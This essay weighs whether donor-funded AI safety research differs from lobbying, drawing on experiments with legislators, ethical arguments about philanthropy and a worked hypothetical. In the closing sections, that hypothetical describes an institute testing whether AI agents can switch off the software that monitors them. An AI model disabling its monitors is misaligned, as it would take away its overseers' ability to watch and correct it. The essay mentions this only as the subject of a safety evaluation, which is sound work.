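Lobbying was more effective in experiments where voters made the contact. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University told MSUToday (2023) that he worked with coalitions asking citizens in New Hampshire and Michigan to contact their legislators in support of major bills. The New Hampshire trial, which used e-mail, had a "substantial" effect on legislators, according to its conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009).

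In the Michigan trial, which Bergan ran with Cole, constituents telephoned a random set of legislators about a particular bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators who got at least one call were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support the bill, whatever their party and however safe their seat. The working paper's abstract, quoted in Washington Monthly, puts the effect at about 12 percentage points. If half of the legislators would have supported the bill anyway, a 12 per cent increase would take support to 56 per cent, while a 12-point increase would take it to 62 per cent.

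*Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that recommends such campaigns, acknowledges that members of Congress represent far more people and get more mail. One call may therefore have less effect in Washington than in Michigan.

Legislators also respond to research about their voters. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The poll was research, since nobody knew in advance what it would show. But it may have influenced votes for much the same reason as the telephone calls, by telling legislators what their constituents think.

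Donors have an advantage earlier in the process, when offices decide whom to meet. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation trying to arrange meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices. All the members attending were campaign donors, but the organisation told only a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. This is good evidence that money buys access, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed a vote.

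### Resources and the status quo in Washington

Trials with one lobbyist or one round of calls can't show how a long dispute turns out when both sides have money. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues, followed 98 policy disputes in Washington over several years. The side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win. On most of the issues the existing policy did not change, so it predicted the outcome much better than resources did.

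The finding is evidence against the idea that a donor can reliably get a new law passed by outspending the opposition, and it should also lower expectations for research that recommends new laws. The money was not necessarily wasted, though. If each side hires another lobbyist whenever the other does, their efforts may cancel out, and neither could safely stop. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying by whichever side had more money at the time.

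A more recent working paper, *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), estimates the effect of lobbying on congressional votes about the environment, health care, immigration and trade. It finds modest effects, which on the whole moved legislators towards their districts' opinions. The study is not an experiment, and it uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbyists' contacts, so its estimates may mix the influence of contributions with that of contacts.

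Votes are only part of what a lobbyist wants. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, point out that few studies link lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on it. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which publish this information. Similar records for AI bills would help people compare a donor's research grants with their lobbying.

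### Why the effects cannot be ranked

| Study | What officials received | Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Research session for mayors | Reminders in use 15–24 months later | +10.3 points for those who came | 5.3 |
| Zelizer | Staff briefing | Cosponsorship | +5.4 points | 2.2 |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Clearly positive result from the city's own trial | City keeps the new version | 30 per cent, against 25 per cent after other results | No clear difference |
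| Camp and colleagues | Staff briefing | Cosponsorship | +4.0 points | 3.1 |
| Camp and colleagues | The same briefing from an advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points | 2.1 |
| Camp and colleagues | Research added to a lobbyist's request, 2016 | Supportive tweet | −1.4 points | 1.4 |
| Camp and colleagues | The same, 2017 | Supportive tweet | −0.9 points | 1.7 |
| Camp and colleagues | Trade association's e-mail | Supportive tweet | 0 | No tweets in either group |
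| Bergan | E-mails from constituents | Votes | "Substantial" | No figure in the conclusion |
| Bergan and Cole | Constituent's call | Support for the bill | About +12 points | No figure in the abstract |
| Kalla and Broockman | News that visitors are donors | Senior official available to meet | Three to four times as often | No figure in the abstract |

The figures in the effects column can't be ranked by size alone, because the outcomes differ in importance. A mayor who starts sending reminder letters has changed policy, though only slightly. A legislator who cosponsors a bill has helped it a little, but it may still die in committee. A tweet takes almost no effort, and a meeting may not lead to anything. A 1-point change in votes on a close and important bill could matter more than a 10-point change in the use of reminder letters.

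The ranking also depends on how the effects are measured. The Brazilian session had the larger effect in percentage points (10.3 against 5.4). But it raised the use of letters by about a third from its starting level, while Zelizer's briefings raised cosponsorship by two-thirds. When the Brazilian effect is measured across everyone invited, as most of the lobbying effects are, it is smaller than Zelizer's in percentage points too.

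The lobbying experiments mostly tested one or two contacts. Companies and advocacy groups pay lobbyists to return for years, learn what a committee chair will accept and be available when someone needs an amendment the same day. An e-mail with a page of research attached is a poor test of that work, much as one briefing would be a poor test of Manne's course for judges.

A donor would also need to know what each effect cost. The Brazilian session drew on six studies, the oldest from 1996, that other people had already paid for. The experiment measured the value of telling mayors about existing research, but most of the cost of research comes from doing the studies. Many studies never reach policymakers this way, so the average research grant probably does much less than the session did.

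### When a briefing is also lobbying

Some of these experiments are hard to classify as either providing information or lobbying. Zelizer's staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed the bills, and he avoided discussing who supported or opposed them. But he was describing pending bills, mostly favourably, to people who could vote on them. One of his handouts, which a lobbyist for veterans could have used unchanged, dealt with university scholarships that students lose once they have taken too many courses. It explained that military training courses counted towards the limit, presented the bill as the solution, and gave the bill's cost as more than $200,000 a year.

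The advocate in the following year's experiment came close to doing that. Since he and the staffer gave legislators the same information, any real difference between them must come from who was speaking and how. How effective an AI safety institute's briefing is would then depend heavily on whether legislators see the institute as a neutral adviser or an interested party. A donor who funds the institute for its neutral reputation may be buying more influence than a lobbyist could offer, because the work does not look like lobbying.

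The Brazilian session was also a borderline case. The instructor presented real findings, but the organisers had chosen a policy they knew to be effective and provided a template for carrying it out. They did not present the case against it or compare it with other uses of the mayors' time.

A cleaner experiment would divide legislators into four groups. One would get a research summary, one a request to support a bill, one both, and one neither. The college lobbyist's experiments compared a request with a request plus research, and the Brazilian experiment compared a session with no session, so neither design can show what the research and the request would each have done alone. With four groups, researchers could also see whether evidence makes a request more persuasive or the request makes legislators distrust the evidence.

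### Effects that a short trial misses

The experiments are still good enough to show, contrary to two common assumptions, that research sometimes changes what officials do and that lobbying does not reliably work. Zelizer's briefings changed what officials did within two years, and the Brazilian session probably did too, while four lobbying attempts by people with good connections had no visible effect. But the results do not show that research is more effective than lobbying, and the telephone calls in Michigan suggest the opposite.

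The experiments also leave out the process Weiss considered most important, in which research gradually changes how officials understand a problem. Hjort and colleagues say their experiment does not capture this. The longest follow-up, in the American cities, came only two to six years after the trials and checked whether a letter was in use, whereas the study of judges could follow rulings for decades. The experiments miss slow forms of lobbying as well. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence when they help set the agenda or draft a bill, which can happen long before anyone asks for cosponsors.

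Following legislators for longer would only partly solve the problem, because they talk to one another. Zelizer found evidence that his briefings also affected the recipients' colleagues. Suppose that 10 per cent of a legislature takes some danger seriously, and researchers brief a random half of the members about it. After a year, the figure is 30 per cent among the briefed and 10 per cent among the rest, so the measured effect is 20 percentage points. After ten years of conversation, the figure is 60 per cent in both groups. The measured effect would then be zero, even if the briefings had started the whole change.

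## Which test separates research from lobbying

In one of the statehouse experiments, a legislative staffer and a volunteer lobbyist gave legislators the same information, yet most people would say only the lobbyist was lobbying. The five tests offer different ways to justify that distinction. The table below applies each test to eight things an AI safety donor can pay for. "Either" means the verdict depends on the details of the example.

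| Work | Purpose | Content | Audience | Means of influence | Funder's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theorem | Research | Research | Research | Research | Research |
| Evaluation | Either | Research | Either | Research | Either |
| Brief without a recommendation | Either | Research | Advocacy | Research | Either |
| Brief for a named bill | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy | Either | Either |
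| Fellowship | Either | No text to judge | Advocacy | Advocacy | Research |
| Model bill | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy | Either |
| Lobbying meeting | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy |
| Campaign advertisement | Advocacy | Either | Either | Advocacy | Advocacy |

The theorem counts as research in every column and the lobbying meeting as advocacy, but all the other examples get mixed results, even the campaign advertisement. The advertisements against Alex Bores attacked his old job at Palantir, and an advertisement like that takes no position on any legislation. It also addresses voters, who can put pressure on officials but are also the general public, a proper audience for research under the audience test.

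### Purpose and content

The best argument for judging work by its purpose is that a person's aims affect how she treats bad news. If audits don't catch dangerous AI models, somebody who wants to know whether they do will report that, while somebody who wants an audit bill to pass has a reason to leave it out.

But purpose is a poor way to classify a grant, because the people involved may want different things, as Manne, his corporate donors and the judges he taught probably did. A political hope also need not spoil the work, as METR's trial of programmers showed with its awkward result. It is more useful to ask what the researchers would do with an unwelcome result. They can answer that in advance by publishing their methods and promising to release whatever they find.

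Anyone can apply the content test to a document without knowing the author's motives or income. But the test misses advocacy that makes no explicit recommendation. A campaigner can simply quote the largest of METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an author can delete the last paragraph of a brief for a licensing bill and let readers draw the conclusion. Pielke's stealth advocates therefore pass, while Alstott, who told senators plainly what he wanted, comes much closer to failing. The test suits a tax inspector, who needs a rule for thousands of documents, but it is a poor guide to how much influence a document will have.

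### Audience and the funder's control

The audience test is the weakest of the five. Under it, Butler and Nickerson's poll for legislators would count as lobbying and Hadfield and Clark's papers on regulatory markets as research, although the poll took no side and the papers proposed a system of regulation. The audience still matters, because specialists can often find a mistake that an official would miss. If they see a result first, somebody competent has probably checked it before a government acts on it. Whether specialists read the work first therefore matters more than who the readers are.

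The test of whether the funder controls the research has a firmer basis. If a donor has no power to stop a study, a sceptical reader knows that an unwelcome result would also have been published. A lawyer can usually check the grant agreement to see whether the donor has that power.

Grant agreements don't show all of a donor's influence, though. A donor can choose a recipient whose views he already knows, as Open Philanthropy did with RAND, and a recipient who wants another grant may follow the donor's wishes without being told to. The *Editors' Introduction* from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) summarises research on the Charles Koch Foundation, which once had representatives on universities' hiring committees and oversight boards. The foundation gave up much of this formal control after public criticism, but the scholars Isaac Kamola, Aaron Supple and Ralph Wilson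 argue that it kept what they call "diffuse donor influence" through vague clauses about "mission alignment".

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, worries about universities that defer to donors in this way. She suggests that they bar donors from decision-making boards, tell them not to expect control, and require broad support within the university for both the project and the relationship with the donor. Her suggestions would also suit an AI safety institute, though an institute with one main funder will find it harder to stay independent than a university with thousands of donors.

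A project is not independent research if its donor can veto the results, but the lack of a veto does not prove that it is independent. The test should also cover anyone else who can block publication, as OpenAI could with METR's evaluation.

### Influence through reasons

The strongest argument for separating research from lobbying is that they influence people by different means. Suppose a senator favours yearly audits of AI developers, and a study finds that auditors miss most dangerous behaviour. She can read the methods and ask a critic to look for mistakes, and if the study is wrong, showing this will remove most of its influence. If a super PAC instead threatens to spend $8 million against her unless she drops the idea, even proof that audits work would not weaken the threat.

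Research can also contradict its funder's position, as RAND's study of biological attacks arguably did. A lobbyist who published such findings would soon lose the client. A study also leaves the decision with officials, who may accept all its numbers and still vote the other way because they care more about something else.

Rob Reich's approval of philanthropic experiments depends on this freedom to say no. His *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* calls foundations institutional oddities that give the rich a louder voice but can redeem themselves through such experiments. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, he replied to critics of an essay that made a similar case, writing that a foundation may influence policy if its innovations "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials".

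Shiffrin adds that such experiments help even when they fail. If a foundation pays for a serious alternative to the government's policy on testing teachers, and the government turns out to be right, the public has better reason to believe it. Similarly, a donor who paid for an honest attempt to show that California's AI audits don't work could strengthen the case for the audits if the attempt failed.

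Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, sets out standards that could separate research from lobbying. He asks for evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and for a consensus that experts reach without outside coercion. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organise that consensus on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports state uncertainty in standard terms and record disagreements. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but he thinks it can manage this conflict of interest as it already does when reviewing papers. AI safety research does not always meet his standards. For example, outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation that METR carried out inside OpenAI, so they have to trust METR's account.

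The defence separates research from campaign money more clearly than from lobbying, because much of what lobbyists supply in Hall and Deardorff's account is also analysis. The influence of campaign money is uncertain too. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) describes two extreme views, one that contributors have considerable influence over legislators and another that they gain relatively little. If contributors gain little, a threat to spend money is still harder to justify than an argument, but research is no longer clearly the smaller exercise of power.

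Some advocacy is defensible too. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, argues in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* that foundations have used advocacy to counter the tobacco, fast food and oil industries. By his reasoning, a donor who funds only studies of AI risk may be leaving the AI companies' lobbyists unopposed. Brest admits that the conservative foundations behind several think tanks also used advocacy to promote deregulation.

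Of the five tests, the means test best explains why some influence is easier to justify. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to find out how the work persuaded people, including whether the donor's name played a part.

### Questions that nobody paid to ask

The strongest reply to the defence of research is that donors influence which harms officials attend to by choosing what gets studied. Opponents who can rebut a study still can't cite one that nobody carried out. Suppose officials could worry about ten harms from AI, and usable evidence on each costs $10 million to produce. A donor pays for evidence on three. Even if all three studies are honest, critics attack them freely, and officials weigh the results with care, the other seven harms still get less attention.

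In *Money in Politics* (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano describes four ways money can influence a political system. It can buy legislators' votes, affect which issues reach the agenda (gatekeeping), influence what the public and legislators think, or give its owners an independent power to limit which policies can succeed. A research grant does not buy votes, but it may well have a gatekeeping effect, and it influences opinion when people read the results. Critics' freedom to rebut the research is a good answer to worries about opinion, but a much weaker one to worries about the agenda. *Money Is the Gatekeeper of Politics*, published in La Vie des idées, makes the stronger claim that gatekeeping matters more than any influence the rich have over a particular politician.

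Saunders-Hastings develops the democratic side of this objection. In a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she describes how the Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they showed that they shared its priorities. She thinks this is close to a campaign gift that depends on a politician's agreement, even if nobody involved was selfish. No official is involved when donors give directly to schools, but she argues that the result can be the same, because the donors' preferences then drive decisions that voters should control. Reckhow (2023), in *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, a review of her book, quotes her remark that the wealthy need not corrupt a political process they can "bypass".

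The nearest parallel in AI is the spread of safety frameworks, which companies adopted with METR's help before any legislature had voted on them. This case is easier to defend than the schools case because legislators in California and New York did vote later, although the frameworks were already common practice by then.

Her objection applies only when donors fund work on matters over which citizens should share control, such as schooling. How much danger a country should accept in return for faster progress in AI is surely one of these matters, but which theorem to prove probably isn't. An evaluation that governments use to decide what is dangerous is much closer to the first.

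Saunders-Hastings also worries about paternalism, which she defines as influencing people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. Funding research raises this worry less than lobbying does. A donor who publishes evidence that AI is dangerous leaves voters to decide what to do about it, but a donor who lobbies to protect voters through a ban most of them oppose does not. The worry doesn't arise in the same way if the donor wants to protect people who have no vote, such as future generations.

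Reich is impatient with donors who deny having this sort of power. In the Boston Review debate, Scott Nielsen said that foundations champion ideas and do not directly influence policy. Reich replied that a foundation's capacity to champion ideas depends on the size of its endowment, which makes foundations "paradigmatic plutocratic actors" even if their influence is indirect.

But Reich also thought the sums were modest. At the time, American governments were spending more than $600 billion a year on schools, while the Gates Foundation gave about $3 billion in grants for all its causes. That comparison is less reassuring in a small field. If philanthropists, companies and governments together spent $500 million a year on some kind of AI safety research, a donor who gave $300 million of it would be funding 60 per cent of the work. Coefficient Giving's share of spending in a field is therefore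 a better measure of its influence than the size of its grants relative to the federal budget.

O'Connor describes a related drawback in *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*. The Gates Foundation's money for the World Health Organization's malaria programmes has saved lives, but he thinks it has also drawn the organisation's attention away from equally important problems. A large grant for AI evaluations could similarly attract engineers who would otherwise study something else, so the donor may redirect more effort than the grant pays for.

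Researchers and their funders can also become a political class. In Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Foundation for American Innovation's Samuel Hammond* (2026), Hammond, an economist who works on AI policy at a think tank, argues that think tanks, nonprofits and their donors have taken over much of what political parties used to do, in a "parallel political process" that voters do not control. He also accepts that the independence of American think tanks brings new and more varied ideas.

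All this influence gets less public scrutiny than a gift to a super PAC. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* points out that rich individuals escape even the disclosure rules and lobbying limits that bind foundations. The reply is therefore strongest against a donor who gives privately, dominates a small field and funds the tests governments rely on, and weak against one of many donors to a university mathematics department.

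### Who should choose what to study

If donors should not choose the questions, someone else has to. In *Scientific Research*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2007) considers this problem for science in general and rejects two familiar answers, that scientists should decide for themselves and that markets should decide for them. A review in American Scientist explains his terms for the alternatives. Under "internal elitism" scientists set the agenda alone, under "external elitism" they share the decision with those who pay, and under "vulgar democracy" research follows whatever a majority of the public prefers. AI safety research is a case of external elitism.

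Kitcher's ideal is an agenda that citizens would agree on if they deliberated well, after scientists had taught them what they needed to know. This avoids a problem with a simple vote, which is that few people know enough about a subject like AI monitoring to judge whether it deserves money. But nobody has ever held such a discussion. Larroulet Philippi argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that the ideal therefore cannot guide action, and that Kitcher does not solve this problem by separating the goal from the means of reaching it. A donor who tried to work out what such citizens would fund might easily conclude that they would choose the work he already funds.

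Saunders-Hastings makes a more practical proposal in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. She suggests cutting the tax breaks for foundations and using the money for a contest anyone could enter. A jury or a lottery would choose the winners, who would each decide how to spend $10 million or $50 million for the public good. She says the idea that rich people are better at this than other citizens deserves "the deepest suspicion".

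Reich answered that her contest sounded much like existing public funders such as the National Science Foundation (NSF). He thought foundations cost the public less, because most of their money is private, and are harder for politicians to punish. His example was a Senate bill to end nearly all NSF funding for political science. That protection matters for AI safety, because a government that wants fast progress could cut off research that might slow it down. This justifies keeping some money outside the government's reach, but it does not show that one couple or one foundation should decide how to spend most of it.

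In the podcast, Saunders-Hastings also suggested limiting the charitable tax deduction to gifts without restrictions. A $1 million gift that METR could spend on anything would then remain deductible, but one restricted to a particular evaluation would not. She did not claim this would immediately end donors' power, and donors would still choose the recipients.

A donor could still give up some control voluntarily. He could let a randomly chosen group of citizens hear from experts who disagree and then decide how to spend a tenth of his research budget. That would be far from Kitcher's ideal, but the donor would at least learn whether the citizens' priorities differ from his own.

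### Research in place of protest

Donors can influence a debate by choosing which questions get asked or which parts of a movement can afford staff. The "channeling thesis" in sociology holds that rich donors steer social movements by paying for professional organisations, which tend to ask for more moderate changes than protesters do. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) had already pointed out the growing role of professionals in such movements. According to AAUP, later research on elite philanthropy generally supports the thesis.

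Suppose a donor offers $500,000 for policy research to a group of 200 volunteers who picket data centres. The group hires three analysts, and the volunteer who organised the pickets now manages the analysts instead. A year later, the group is best known for its reports on electricity use, though nobody told it to stop picketing. The reports may achieve more than the pickets did, but the donor has helped to decide whether the public hears from the group's analysts or its picketers.

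If this thesis is right, a donor who funds research to stay out of politics has not stayed out, because research competes with protest and lobbying for people's time and he has backed research. Parts of AI safety fit the thesis. By Green-Lowe's count, researchers far outnumber advocates in AI governance, and METR's safety frameworks are a milder measure than licensing.

Other facts fit it less well. Donors who favour AI safety have also paid for a lot of campaigning, and voters rejected data centres even though so much safety money had gone to research. The AAUP introduction strongly opposes donor influence, and the research it cites concerns other movements. Donors may also choose moderate groups rather than make groups more moderate, and the two are hard to tell apart. A researcher could try by comparing groups before and after their first large grant. If funded groups went from ten protests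 a year to four while similar unfunded groups went from ten to nine, the grants would probably account for five of the six protests lost.

### A matter of degree

Based on the table, there seems to be no single line between research and lobbying. Work can resemble research in some respects and lobbying in others, to varying degrees. This picture is more accurate than a sharp boundary, but it is unclear whether it helps a donor decide what to fund.

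Combining the five tests into one score doesn't separate research from lobbying. Suppose each project gets a mark on each test, from 0 for pure research to 1 for pure lobbying. The first project is an independent scholar's brief for a named bill, and the second is a balanced public report that the donor may suppress.

| Project | Purpose | Content | Audience | Means | Control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
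| Scholar's brief for a bill | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Report the donor may suppress | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |

The brief looks more like lobbying. But if control counts three times as much as each other test, the brief's average falls to 2.5 / 7, or 0.36, and the report's rises to 4 / 7, or 0.57. This reverses the ranking, and since nothing in the projects shows which weights are correct, a donor could always choose the ones that suited him.

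Funders do better to apply the tests separately, each to the question it answers well. If they or anyone else can suppress the results, they should not defend the project as independent research, whatever its other merits. If the work backs a measure and goes to people who can vote on it, it is advocacy, and funders should say so and be ready to justify it as such. If critics cannot examine the evidence, funders should not claim that the work persuades only by giving reasons.

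Brest doubts that the law could ever sort good advocacy from bad, because he sees no plausible standard that politics or the constitution would allow. But donors can hold their own gifts to standards that no legislature could fairly impose on everyone.

### One evaluation, changed one feature at a time

In a hypothetical project, a donor gives an institute $1 million to test whether AI agents can switch off the software that monitors them. The institute publishes its methods before it starts, runs five tests and releases all the results to everyone at the same time. The donor hopes for stricter rules but has no say over the report. The table changes one feature of this project at a time and shows how each version would be judged.

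| Version | Purpose | Content | Audience | Means of influence | Funder's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | Research | Research | Research | Research | Research |
| Funder approves the text | Research | Research | Research | Either | Advocacy |
| Release timed to a vote | Either | Research | Either | Either | Research |
| Draft bill attached and sent to senators | Advocacy | Advocacy | Advocacy | Either | Research |
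| Different danger tested | Research | Research | Research | Research | Research |

The funder's right to approve the text changes the classification immediately, even if he never uses it, because readers can no longer be sure that they are seeing everything. Suppose the monitoring software is secure, but each of the five tests has a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If one test gave a false alarm, the original report would also show the four reassuring results, but the funder could cut those four and leave readers with only the alarm. A right to comment on factual errors would not change the classification, as long as the institute could ignore the comments.

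The timing of a release is harder to judge. Weiss observed that officials rarely use findings that arrive after they have decided, so an institute that hurries to finish before a vote may just be doing its job well. But if the institute finishes in March and holds the report until two days before a vote in June, opponents lose three months in which to check the findings, and the ability to check was the main reason for treating research differently. American tax law would probably not count the delayed release as lobbying, because the report names no bill.

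When the institute attaches a draft bill and takes it to senators, it is lobbying in the ordinary sense, though this doesn't change whether the evaluation is true. Suppose that drafting the bill and meeting the senators takes $20,000 of the $1 million. If the report takes no view on the bill, probably only that $20,000 counts as lobbying for tax purposes, and a private foundation could safely pay the other $980,000. But the senators may take the draft seriously because of the evaluation, so lobbying's share of the project could be far larger than 2 per cent if measured by influence rather than cost.

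The last change does not alter the result of any test. If the donor had paid for a study of racial bias in hiring software instead, officials would have learned about a different danger, but the project would still have counted as research under all five tests. The tests apply only after somebody has chosen the question, so they cannot detect the power to choose it, which concerns Saunders-Hastings and Reich most.

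The donor can reduce that power a little by publishing his reasons for choosing monitoring and listing the proposals he turned down. He could also set aside $100,000 of the grant for a critic who thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants to find faults in the tests. The critic might well show that the agents are less capable than the institute believed, but the discussion would still be about monitoring software.
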